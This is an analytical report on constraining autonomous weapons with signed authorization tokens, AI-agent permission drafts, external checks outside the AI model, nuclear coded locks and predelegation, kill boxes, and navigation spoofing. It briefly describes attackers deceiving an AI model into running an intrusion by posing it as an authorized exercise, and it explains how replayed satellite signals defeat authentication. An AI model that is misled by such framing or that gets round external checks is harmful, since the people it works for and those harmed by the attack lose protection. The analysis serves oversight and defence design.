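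*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a token system designed for damaged or hostile networks. A verifier uses only the signed statements it already has, and a chain grants only the authority that all its links share. Authority from separate chains cannot be combined. If one officer authorizes the northern half of the box all night and another authorizes the whole box for one hour, a munition may not treat the whole box as authorized all night. Cancellation is also a signed statement, so a munition can check it offline once it has arrived. If a cancellation reaches only five of the twelve munitions, those five stop, and the other seven correctly verify from the statements they hold that they may continue.

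### The 2026 drafts for AI agents

Software companies have a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for a user without asking about every step. In 2026 several engineers proposed formats for agents' permissions as Internet-Drafts, working documents that circulate through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft expires after six months and has no official standing.

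Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, proposes a signed document that states the permitted actions, their constraints and the period of validity. His example is an agent that books travel. The draft comes closer to a mission envelope than a macaroon does, because each grant of authority is labelled "allow", "hold" or "forbid". An action that meets the conditions of an "allow" grant may proceed, while one under "hold" waits for a decision. An action is denied if it falls under "forbid" or no grant matches it. The invented mission could allow attacks on radars at least 500 m from a listed site and hold attacks on nearer ones. Each subordinate down the chain of command could change "allow" to "hold", or either to "forbid", but could not loosen a label.

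Each condition on a grant must be an exact match, a list of accepted values or a range of whole numbers. The box is easy to write as two ranges, 0 to 10,000 m eastward and 0 to 8,000 m northward. The civilian estimate is harder because forecasts are often decimals, which the draft does not accept. Software would have to round an estimate of 2.4 before the check, and the attack would pass if the software rounded down.

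A macaroon's holder narrows it by adding a condition, which can only exclude cases. Under Kroehl's scheme, the subordinate instead writes a new document, and the verifier compares it with the original item by item, rejecting it if it cannot confirm that the new one is at least as strict. The new document is easier for a commander to read because it lists one set of hours instead of two overlapping ones, but the comparison requires additional software that can contain mistakes.

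Kroehl sets strict rules for copying and counting. To guard against copying, the verifier sends the agent a fresh random number, which the agent must sign with its own key and return. A verifier that cannot keep a required count must reject the document, and machines that accept the same single-use document must share the record of its use. Munitions that share a limit of eight would therefore have to stop attacking if they lost contact with each other. This would enforce the limit, but it would also let the enemy end the mission by jamming their communications.

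One provision would suit a weapon badly because it lets the party that granted the authority approve an action the check has denied. The approval covers only that action, and the denial stays on record. In the invented mission, an attack with an estimated toll of three is forbidden outright. With this override, the commander could approve it over the radio, and the limit would become another escalation gate.

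*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) focuses on human approval. OAuth is a protocol that lets a user authorize one website to act on their account at another. In this draft, a person approves a task once, and a server records the task and the authority derived from it, each with a digest that would reveal later changes. The agent gets short-lived tokens from the server for as long as the approval stands. Widening the task requires a new approval. Withdrawing the approval stops the server from issuing more tokens, but tokens already issued can keep working until they expire.

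Recording the task matters because the limits in the invented order do not include the commander's reason for destroying the radars. An order in this format could include the purpose, "clear a route for the aircraft", and an investigator could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it. But the munitions could still attack radars far from the route. McGuinness states that the design does not evaluate individual actions or check whether they serve the purpose, and that agents taking consequential actions need a further layer that does. The draft also allows only one accountable approver and leaves approval by several people to future work.

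*AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026) addresses orders that have gone out of date. In its example, a warehouse robot has a signed instruction to collect a trolley from bay 7, but someone has moved the trolley to bay 4. The instruction is now wrong, although its signature is still valid, so a separate evaluator reports both "signature valid" and "decision denied". The same report would be correct in the invented mission after refugees enter the box at 03:00. The evaluator needs current evidence, preferably from sources independent of the machine requesting to act, but a jammed munition may have only its own sensors.

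Neither these engineers nor the designers of macaroons, Biscuit and Vouchsafe name a fielded weapon that checks such tokens. One may exist, since armed forces seldom publish how their weapons verify orders. But the case for using these tokens in weapons is based on their mathematics and their use in software, not on military experience.

### Enforcement outside the AI model

A token has no effect unless some computer refuses to release the weapon without it. In his Modern War Institute article, Oktenli proposes an outside check that would treat the AI model as a black box, because units will field systems they did not build and cannot fully inspect. His main evidence is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. By presenting the work as an authorized defensive exercise, the attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations, with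 people involved at only a few points. Attackers could not use the same deception on a separate computer that compares a clock with 06:00.

The protection covers some of the invented mission's conditions better than others. A separate computer with its own clock, memory and satellite receiver could check the hour, its own count and the munition's position without relying on the AI. It would still depend on the munition's recognition software for the target class, and normally on the AI or related software for the civilian estimate. Engineers could make the target class harder to fake by giving that computer its own sensor, such as a receiver that confirms the target is sending radar pulses.

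The cyberattack is also an imperfect precedent, because the attackers were operating the model themselves and could have switched off any check that ran on their own computers. Oktenli's remedy works only if someone other than the person misusing the system controls the check. A munition meets that condition while the commander's technicians control its hardware, but it may not after capture.

A good engineering argument also supports the separation, independent of the cyberattack. A program that compares a few numbers with fixed limits is small enough for testers to try every boundary, such as one second before and after 06:00, or a toll of two and a toll of three. Nobody can be that thorough in testing a network that recognizes radars in camera images. McPhillips reaches a similar conclusion from the software side, that a machine should not make the final decision about whether its own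 authority is still valid.

Oktenli would also make the weapon wait for authorization before any high-stakes action and abort if none arrives within a limited time, though he does not say how long. A circling munition can wait a minute at the risk of losing its target. The warship in the earlier example has about 13 seconds to spare, and if it waits that long and then does nothing, the missile hits. Inaction is a safe default only where waiting does less harm than acting wrongly. Oktenli partly accounts for this by tying autonomy to the stakes, so that a machine may reposition itself or collect sensor data on its own but needs a human's consent to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. He does not discuss a ship's self-defence, in which the most urgent action is also the use of a weapon.

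In the invented mission, the default to inaction lets the enemy protect a radar by parking it 400 m from a hospital and jamming the link. That is a real military disadvantage, but the opposite default would be worse, because jamming would then turn every case that needs a human decision into an approved attack. The commander can send another mission against a surviving radar but cannot undo deaths at the hospital.

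A munition that aborts still carries explosives and has limited fuel, so it has to come down somewhere. An order should specify where, or how the munition is to make itself harmless, but the invented order does not.

Oktenli's proposal is weakest on the danger that permissible steps add up to serious harm. He writes that each of his three design properties addresses one of three gaps. The outside check addresses manipulation and the pause addresses slow human review, which leaves the link between autonomy and stakes to address accumulation. But rating the stakes of each strike still checks only one strike at a time. Eight attacks with an estimated two deaths each would all pass this check, just as they pass the token's. A cap on total estimated deaths, such as six for the whole night, would stop the attacks after the third. But the cap would be another running total, which munitions that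 have lost contact with one another cannot keep.

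## Coded locks and advance orders for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running example of weapons that need a code to work. The United States began fitting coded locks to them in the early 1960s. In the same years, a few American commanders held secret orders that let them use nuclear weapons without asking the president. Those orders limited where and against whom the commanders could act, much as a mission envelope does, but the locks could not check those limits.

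### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

Around 1960 the United States kept many of its nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. Visiting inspectors saw allied pilots on alert in aircraft loaded with working American bombs, and the only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy wondered whether control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until officials had a plan for locks.

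Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buy them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether US or allied forces held it. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated in an attached memo that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The order called the device a "permissive link", but it is now usually called a *permissive action link*, or PAL.

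Wiesner listed four dangers that a lock might address, from easiest to hardest: a deranged individual, a failure to meet the legal and political requirements of US control, unauthorized use by US or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and seizure by an organized group or a foreign power. He expected the available equipment to stop the individual and deter the troops. To defeat a foreign power that had captured a weapon, engineers would have to make the weapon destroy itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock.

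The general design of coded locks is public, though the details are secret. Someone enters a number through a connector near the weapon's surface. Deep inside the weapon, a small decoder holds a switch in the arming circuit open and closes it only when it receives the right number. A thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass the decoder. Early locks used three or four digits. Later ones use six or twelve, disable the weapon after too many wrong entries, and damage it so badly if someone tries to cut past the lock that it has to go back to the factory.

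Even a twelve-digit code is short compared with a macaroon's signature. A computer that made a billion guesses a second would try all the possible codes in about 17 minutes, compared with 10²² years for a 128-bit signature. The limit on attempts protects the code. If a weapon allowed ten tries, a thief would have one chance in 100 billion of guessing the code.

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders it and never works otherwise. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also make an authorized attack fail, because the code may not arrive. Wiesner answered that commanders could send the code wherever they could send an order to fire. He added that officers at any level could hold the code, including the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. The amount of control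 the lock gave a president therefore depended on who had the code.

His programme left out one weapon, the Davy Crockett, because it was small and troops might deploy it far forward. Of the weapons in the memo, it was probably the most similar to a loitering munition.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. In March 1963 the government gave the NATO locks the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. Five months later it postponed a decision on similar locks for Minuteman until it had a feasibility report, according to Rizzuto's *Permissive link for Minuteman*.

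Minuteman missiles did acquire a coded launch panel, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, argued that for years it protected nothing. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claimed that the eight-digit code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to a 1973 edition, the code switches will be at 00000000 "under normal conditions", so a crew might still have changed them in wartime. But the launch checklist had no step for entering a code, only one for turning a switch that unlocked the missiles. A step for entering a code first appears in the March 1978 edition.

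The best evidence is a passage that Blair quotes from the 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. To save money, the command wanted fewer crew members. Those who remained would be on duty more often, so it planned to let one of the two officers in each launch centre sleep during a shift. To compensate, it had to end each centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the unlocking code. Headquarters would now send the code with the order to fire. Until this change, the crews had the code beside them, so even if the Air Force's denial about the digits is correct, they could have unlocked the missiles without hearing from anyone.

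In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) objects to calling the Minuteman panel a PAL. A PAL is inside the bomb, while the panel controlled the missile and would not have protected a warhead that someone had removed. Bellovin also writes that PALs were meant for captured weapons and had nothing to do with American launch officers. That claim is too strong for the weapons in Europe, since Wiesner's list included unauthorized use by US forces, but it helps explain the zeros. The Pentagon worried that a faulty lock or procedure would stop a missile from working when ordered, and few people expected an enemy to capture a silo in the American interior.

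Britain relied on people and procedures for much longer. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) describes a BBC finding that British submarine commanders could, in theory, launch without a code from the prime minister's office, though the Defence Ministry defended its safeguards. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) quotes the BBC's account that until 1998 one person could arm the air force's nuclear bombs with a bicycle-lock key and no code.

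The US Navy also kept PALs off its weapons at sea, where capture is unlikely and radio contact can be poor. Launching from a submarine instead took several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. Requiring so many people to take part can justify doing without a code, but that justification does not apply to a loitering munition, which has nobody on board who could refuse.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

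When Kennedy ordered the locks, he had inherited a policy that gave commanders more freedom to use nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower wanted commanders to be able to respond if an attack killed the president or cut communications. In April 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. On 22 May 1957 he approved a wider authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Officials then spent two and a half years writing instructions, which Eisenhower approved for the main commanders in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

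These orders contained many limits. A February 1957 draft, summarized in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020), excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor US forces. Commanders could use only the necessary size and number of weapons, against only the necessary military targets, and the draft required an immediate report to the president. In the final version, an attack on forces abroad counted only if the enemy evidently intended to make a "major" force militarily ineffective (National Security Archive, 2001).

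The advance orders also limited where commanders could use nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's later summary of the declassified papers, commanders defending forces overseas could use them against the attackers but could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. They could act without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. Otherwise, they had to make every effort to reach him consistent with preserving their commands.

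The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces the copy for the head of the Strategic Air Command, with large parts blacked out. That copy allowed the use of nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", and only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor. This time limit was unusual because it depended on making contact, so it could not be checked with a clock.

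Eisenhower expected only six or seven top commanders to read his advance instructions for using nuclear weapons, and to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. He also objected to commanders delegating their authority to use the weapons without his specific approval. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that Eisenhower wanted a senior defence official to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions.

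### How broadly commanders could read them

In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written in 1958, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, examined the wording of a draft of the instructions. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault posing an immediate and vital military threat, but gave as an example one submarine trying to enter a major US harbour underwater. Lay questioned a sentence that let a commander assume an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet or Chinese side, because in a Middle Eastern war it might belong to a country in the region. He also noted that permission to hit all elements of an attacking force, even inside Soviet or Chinese territory, could turn defence into retaliation once the weapons had a long enough range.

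Officials narrowed that draft, but Eisenhower still had doubts when they brought him a new version in December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Gordon Gray, answered that they applied to any attack that threatened to destroy US forces overseas. Eisenhower then wondered whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also cited Japanese aircraft's sinking of the US gunboat *Panay* in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war.

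Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, assured Eisenhower that the paper stated only principles and that each commander would get specific instructions. These instructions listed several kinds of attack but still left commanders broad authority. Burr gives the example that if Soviet-led forces had overrun US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have started using nuclear weapons. Burr adds that this was consistent with the planning of the time, which called for early nuclear use in a major European war, so Eisenhower probably knew how broad the authority was and accepted it.

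The rule for lost communications is harder to defend. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and use them to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume an attack on the United States only after establishing that communication was impossible. This guarded against haste, but it also treated a loss of communication as evidence of nuclear war. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that the attack had happened, which a loss of communication cannot establish.

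### What later presidents did with them

In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing substantial Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the advance orders in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In 1962 he ordered locks for the NATO weapons, which made it harder for an allied pilot or a junior officer to fire one without permission. The locks were compatible with the advance orders as long as the authorized commanders could obtain the codes.

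McNamara turned against the policy after the Cuban crisis. In January 1963, according to documents from the National Security Archive, he told officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson renew the instructions. Johnson approved a version that was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and during that year's election campaign he denied that any such authority existed.

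Blair's research suggests that some form of the policy lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a White House official declined to comment, but other sources said parts of the policy still existed. The official position today is that only the president can order nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces that position to a 1948 National Security Council paper. It was therefore already US policy when Eisenhower signed his advance orders, and it does not prevent a president from deciding years ahead.

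### Bombers that turned back

The Strategic Air Command's bombers followed a different rule for what to do if no message arrived. In 1958 the Air Force worried that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground before anyone had decided to launch them. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes the plan the Air Force called "Fail Safe". Crews would take off on warning and fly toward their targets, but turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" message. The command later called this "positive control".

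Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews headed for the turning point without knowing whether they were on an exercise. From September to December 1958, Operation Head Start kept armed B-52 bombers continuously in the air on a route from Maine over Canada and Greenland. The National Security Archive explains that headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and that a different kind of message would have committed them to combat.

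Positive control let the Air Force launch bombers on a doubtful warning, because a false alarm would only waste fuel and carry some risk of an accident. A Minuteman missile could not fly toward its target and wait for a decision, so any check on it had to come before launch. But an enemy who destroyed headquarters or blocked its radio could keep the attack order from reaching the bombers, and they would all turn back. Eisenhower's instructions partly addressed this by letting the head of the Strategic Air Command order the attack if nobody could reach the president.

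### What a code leaves out

A coded lock controls whether anyone can use a weapon, but not where, when or against what target. Once opened, it limits nothing until someone locks it again. Later locks let one code open a selected group of weapons, but they still restrict only which weapons work.

| | Place and target | Duration | If no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | no limit | until someone relocks it | the weapon stays locked |
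| Bomber under positive control | the target in the war plan | one flight | the crew turns back |
| Eisenhower's instructions | attacking forces, with Soviet territory only after an attack on the United States | until the commander can reach the president | the commander may act after trying to communicate |
| Invented mission | air-defence radars in a box of 10 by 8 km | 02:00 to 06:00 | attacks may continue, except within 500 m of a listed site |

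If the commander of the invented mission had only a coded lock, a technician would enter the code shortly before 02:00, and all twelve munitions would be ready to fire. The lock would not stop a munition from attacking if it drifted out of the box or was still flying at 06:30. The token adds limits like those in Eisenhower's instructions, in a form that a computer can test at each attack.

Much of Eisenhower's text could not be translated that way. The rule about Soviet territory could become a line on a map, but "grave necessity" and an enemy's evident intention could not be reduced to numbers. Commanders had to judge these things, and Eisenhower trusted them to recognize that an incident like the sinking of the *Panay* was not the start of a war. The invented mission replaces such judgments with numerical limits, such as an estimated civilian toll of two. These limits are easier to enforce,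 but a munition could not use them to recognize that an attack within them would be foolish.

### Cheap weapons that lose contact

The Davy Crockett's small size would no longer be a reason to leave out a lock, because a modern chip that can check a token in microseconds fits easily in a small drone. Nuclear protections against capture are harder to copy. A tamper-resistant barrier that makes sense for a bomb stored for decades may cost too much for a munition that flies once. The capture of a loitering munition also matters far less than the capture of a nuclear weapon, because the munition could kill several people but could not destroy a city.

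The low value of each munition also makes positive control easier to accept. If jamming makes twelve munitions return or abort, the commander loses one night's attack and can try again. Eisenhower feared losing the ability to retaliate at all, which is a much stronger reason to let subordinates act without contact. That reason does not apply to a strike on air-defence radars, though a commander whose aircraft need a clear route that night has a similar but weaker one.

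Lost contact is also weaker evidence of a catastrophe on a modern battlefield. In 1959 a commander who had tried every channel and heard nothing had some reason to suspect one, but a munition over a jammed front loses contact even on an ordinary night. It has no way to determine whether the commander is dead, has approved the attack or has been trying for an hour to stop it. An order should therefore not give munitions more authority when the link fails, and the invented order does not.

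Eisenhower had two and a half years to revise instructions for a handful of senior commanders, and his officials still found phrases that could be read more broadly than intended. An army that launches loitering munitions every night would need many such orders, often written by junior officers in an hour or two. Standard templates would help those officers avoid omissions, such as a missing target class, but would not help them judge whether the area covered by that night's order contains too many civilians.

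The Minuteman panel suggests how such a system could stop restricting attacks in practice. Under pressure to keep weapons ready, a unit might load every munition with a standing order that covered the whole front for a month, in case jamming kept a narrower order from arriving. Each munition would still check the signature, hour and position before every attack, but almost every attack would pass. Inspectors who tested only whether the software worked would find no fault, so they would also have to compare the area and hours in each order with what that night's mission needed.

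## Kill boxes, clocks and false satellite signals

Commanders limited fire by place and time long before anyone proposed signed orders for machines. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the practice to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany divided the map into squares called *kill boxes* to coordinate attacks by bombers, helicopters and artillery. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) reports that each box was about 30 nautical miles (56 km) long in the 1991 Gulf War. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US planners divided each box into nine squares of 10 by 10 nautical miles. Each square is more than four times the size of the invented mission's box.

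While a kill box is open, aircrews may attack ground targets inside it without further coordination with the commander who set it up. The 2003 procedures kept artillery shells below an agreed altitude so they would not hit the aircraft. In 2005 a manual for all the US services introduced blue boxes for attacks from the air and purple boxes that also allow artillery.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) warns that a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Crews must still follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The box establishes whether friendly forces might be in the way, but a pilot still has to find and identify a target, which the munition does itself in the invented mission.

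A *no-fire area* prohibits fire or its effects inside a boundary, with two exceptions. The headquarters that set it up can approve fire for individual missions, and a commander whose troops are attacked from inside it can fire back with the minimum force needed to protect them. The invented mission's 500 m gate resembles a no-fire area whose only exception is approval from a person. Under the gate's wording, a munition could not strike beside a hospital without that approval, even if nearby troops urgently needed defending.

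US forces have had trouble passing kill boxes between computers. The main air-planning system used a 2004 message format with no code for a kill box, so staffs could not carry out many of the instructions in the 2014 and 2018 manuals on their systems. The doctrine writers did not discover this until 2020. A test in 2021 produced a workable standard, but Fillman and DeFore report that staffs still had to track by hand whether each box was open. They add that headquarters in past large wars may have updated the airspace order up to 12 times a day during the opening phase. At that rate, a munition that lost contact at 02:00 would miss about two updates before 06:00.

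### Carey's case against approving every shot

In August 2026 Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposed extending kill boxes to autonomous weapons. His Lieber Institute article, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), claims that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack. To give that approval, an operator needs a working communications link, enough time and enough attention, and Carey argues that Ukrainian operators often have none of these.

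Carey cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front, where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link, so drones finish the attack with automatic guidance, and the operator's involvement often ends when the drone locks on to a target a few hundred metres away. Where links survive, operators report more attacks than they can meaningfully review. Carey compares their approvals to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He accepts that operators can still approve attacks deliberately in quieter areas, or when they control drones through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam.

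Carey's evidence about jamming supports a narrower conclusion than his headline. If an operator chooses a vehicle and the drone locks on before the link fails, a person has still selected the target. The jamming removes the chance to call off the attack in the last few hundred metres. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone could still count as semi-autonomous. His evidence about overloaded operators is a stronger argument against per-shot approval, though he gives no figures for how many targets an operator reviews or how often the reviews fail.

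ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report not specific to Ukraine, similarly attributes rubber-stamping to short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. But it warns that it becomes harder for humans to keep up as armed forces commit to buying autonomous weapons, which implies that purchasing decisions still matter. An army could assign fewer drones to each operator or buy more drones controlled by cable. Carey instead treats the loss of per-shot approval as a fact that commanders must work around.

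Armies other than Ukraine's will probably also have to work around unreliable links. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. The difference between poor and none matters because a link too weak to carry video for approving a target might still carry a short message cancelling the mission.

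### A map of permissions

Carey wants commanders to make two decisions before launch. They would choose each weapon's program, which sets its permitted target classes, rules and level of autonomy, much as an Aegis warship's commander chooses among preset defence modes. They would also divide the battlefield into cells, classify each cell by risk, and give it a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time. Testers would separately certify how well each type of weapon performs each program.

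In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified weapon could attack a defined target class on its own until the cell expired. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating could attack on its own, and any other weapon would need a human decision. The weapon would carry the whole map from launch and change mode when it crossed a cell boundary or a time limit passed. When a cell expired, the weapon would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation. Loading one in flight would again require a link.

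The commander of the invented mission could divide the box into 80 cells of one square kilometre. Cells along a road might expire at 03:00 because refugees could use it, while cells in open country stayed active until 06:00. When refugees arrived on the road at 03:00, the munitions would already have lost permission to attack there, without receiving any message. This improves on one expiry time for the whole box, but only if the commander guesses the right road. Carey's lowest-risk cells would also be stricter than the invented order, which permits some civilian harm anywhere in the box.

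The map would also help investigators, because it would record who set each boundary and when. They could then check whether the officer had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified. Carey concedes that keeping the classifications right as the battle moves is "the real work". Like Directive 3000.09, his proposal sets no maximum duration.

He argues that place and time are practical limits because a weapon can check them without a live link. An inertial navigator and an onboard clock keep working under jamming. The clock meets nearly all his requirements, but the navigator is much less dependable over four hours.

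### A clock that nobody can reset

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal. If the crystal is accurate to one part in a million, its error over four hours is at most

14,400 s × 0.000001 = 0.0144 s

or about 14 milliseconds. Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues, in *It’s Galileo time*, calculated worst-case errors for mass-market crystals used in satellite receivers, allowing for temperature changes and ageing. Most would stay within 165 seconds over two years without a reset. This averages 2.6 parts per million, or about 0.04 seconds over four hours. The calculation was for road vehicles, and a munition may shake harder and get colder, but even an error a hundred times larger would move the 06:00 deadline by only about four seconds.

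A restart in flight is more dangerous. If the power fails briefly and the clock has no battery of its own, the munition loses the correct time. Its software could take the time from a satellite or radio signal, but an enemy could be sending that signal. If an order expired at 06:00, a false reading of 05:00 at 07:00 would make it valid again. Setting the clock forward past 06:00 would only end the mission early.

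Ardizzon and colleagues rule out setting a clock from received signals while it is running alone. In the invented mission, technicians could set each clock by cable before launch and give it a separate battery. If a clock still lost the time, the software would refuse every attack. The commander would occasionally waste a munition because of a power fault, but that is worth accepting to prevent an attack hours after the authorization ended.

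### The box shrinks

An inertial navigator measures a munition's accelerations and turns and adds them up to estimate how far it has moved from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts from the true position. Carey answers that engineers can measure this drift, and that nobody should certify a weapon for a cell if the weapon's position is too uncertain. He does not give a drift rate.

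Suppose the error grows steadily by up to 1.85 km (one nautical mile) an hour, in any direction, from a last good position at 02:00. After t hours, the true position could be 1.85t km from the calculated one. To be sure of being inside the box, the munition must calculate that it is at least that far from every edge. The margin comes off both ends of each side, which leaves an area of

A(t) = (10 − 3.7t) × (8 − 3.7t) square kilometres.

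After one hour, this is 6.3 × 4.3 = 27 square kilometres, or 34 per cent of the original 80. It reaches zero after about 2 hours 10 minutes, when 3.7t equals 8.

| Time | Possible error | Area where the munition can be sure | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 0 km | 80 km² | 100% |
| 02:30 | 0.9 km | 50 km² | 63% |
| 03:00 | 1.85 km | 27 km² | 34% |
| 04:00 | 3.7 km | 1.6 km² | 2% |
| 04:10 | 4.0 km | 0 km² | 0% |

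From 04:10 to 06:00 the order would still be valid, but no munition could confirm that it was in the authorized area. A cheap navigator might drift faster than 1.85 km an hour. If that figure were a typical error and not a maximum, some munitions would also stray further than the table allows.

Drift also affects the gate around protected sites. A munition locates a radar relative to itself, so any error in its own position carries over to the radar's calculated position. At 03:00 the calculated position would have to be at least 2.35 km from a hospital to guarantee that the true distance exceeded 500 m. A circle of that radius covers 17 square kilometres, compared with 0.8 for a 500 m circle. With a single hospital at the centre of the box, only about 10 square kilometres would remain where the calculated position could rule out the need for human approval.

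Carey's smaller cells make the problem worse. In a cell one kilometre across, a munition's location is reliable enough for only 16 minutes after its last good position fix. If neighbouring cells have the same permissions, the boundary between them does not matter, but a munition near a stricter cell would have to follow the stricter rule. A certificate issued before launch cannot settle this, because the same munition might meet a cell's requirement at 02:10 and fail it at 04:00. The computer that checks the token would have to recalculate the position uncertainty throughout the flight.

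A commander could accept some uncertainty and let a munition attack whenever its calculated position was inside the box. At 03:00 it might then hit a radar 1.85 km outside the box. This could be tolerable in empty desert but not beside a town. The order should state the permitted position error, because otherwise the programmer who writes the check will decide it.

### False positions

Satellite navigation would remove the drift if its signals were reliable. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver calculates its own position from the arrival times of several signals. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (*jamming*) or send imitations (*spoofing*).

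In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas demonstrated GPS spoofing for the US Department of Homeland Security at White Sands, New Mexico. They diverted a drone from about a kilometre away with a device they had built for less than $1,000, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the test as the first successful demonstration of its kind. The drone was a civilian model, as GPS World's *Drone Hack* notes, and was hovering when the team took control, according to SecurityWeek. The test showed that spoofing works against unprotected receivers, but it did not include a military receiver.

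The best-known military case is much less certain. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer told the media that Iran had taken control of the drone's satellite navigation. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* describes a version of this account as likely but unproven. A malfunction could also have brought the aircraft down, so the case is weak evidence of what a spoofer can do to a military drone.

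Interference has since become common enough for civilian satellite operators to add protection. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from the European Union's space agency (EUSPA), describes interference as increasing but gives no figures. The agency declared its authentication service for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, operational in July 2025.

### What authentication stops

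OSNMA lets a receiver confirm that navigation data came from Galileo. A satellite sends the data, then about 30 seconds later sends a tag calculated from the data and a secret key, much as a macaroon's signature is calculated. After another 30 seconds, it reveals the key. The receiver uses the key to recalculate the tag and checks that the result matches the tag it received. It also checks that the key belongs to a chain that began with a key signed by Galileo's operators.

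The delay prevents forgery because nobody outside the system has the key when the tag arrives. Once the key is public, anyone can use it to make a convincing tag for false data, so the receiver has to know whether a message arrived before or after its key became public. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) requires the receiver's clock to agree with Galileo's to within 30 seconds, or about five and a half minutes for a slower version of the check. A quartz clock set before launch can easily meet this requirement, but a clock that has restarted under jamming needs outside help to do so.

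OSNMA stops an enemy from forging navigation data, but a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of the signals as well as from the data in them. An enemy can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. The receiver then calculates the position of the recording equipment, and every message passes authentication because Galileo sent it. The European Union states that a position calculated from authenticated data is not itself authenticated.

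Such an attack could direct the invented mission against the commander's own side. Suppose the enemy records signals inside the box and rebroadcasts them to a munition still over friendly territory. The munition calculates that it has reached the box. The friendly air-defence radars below it match the target class, and if none of them is near a listed site, every condition in the token appears to be met.

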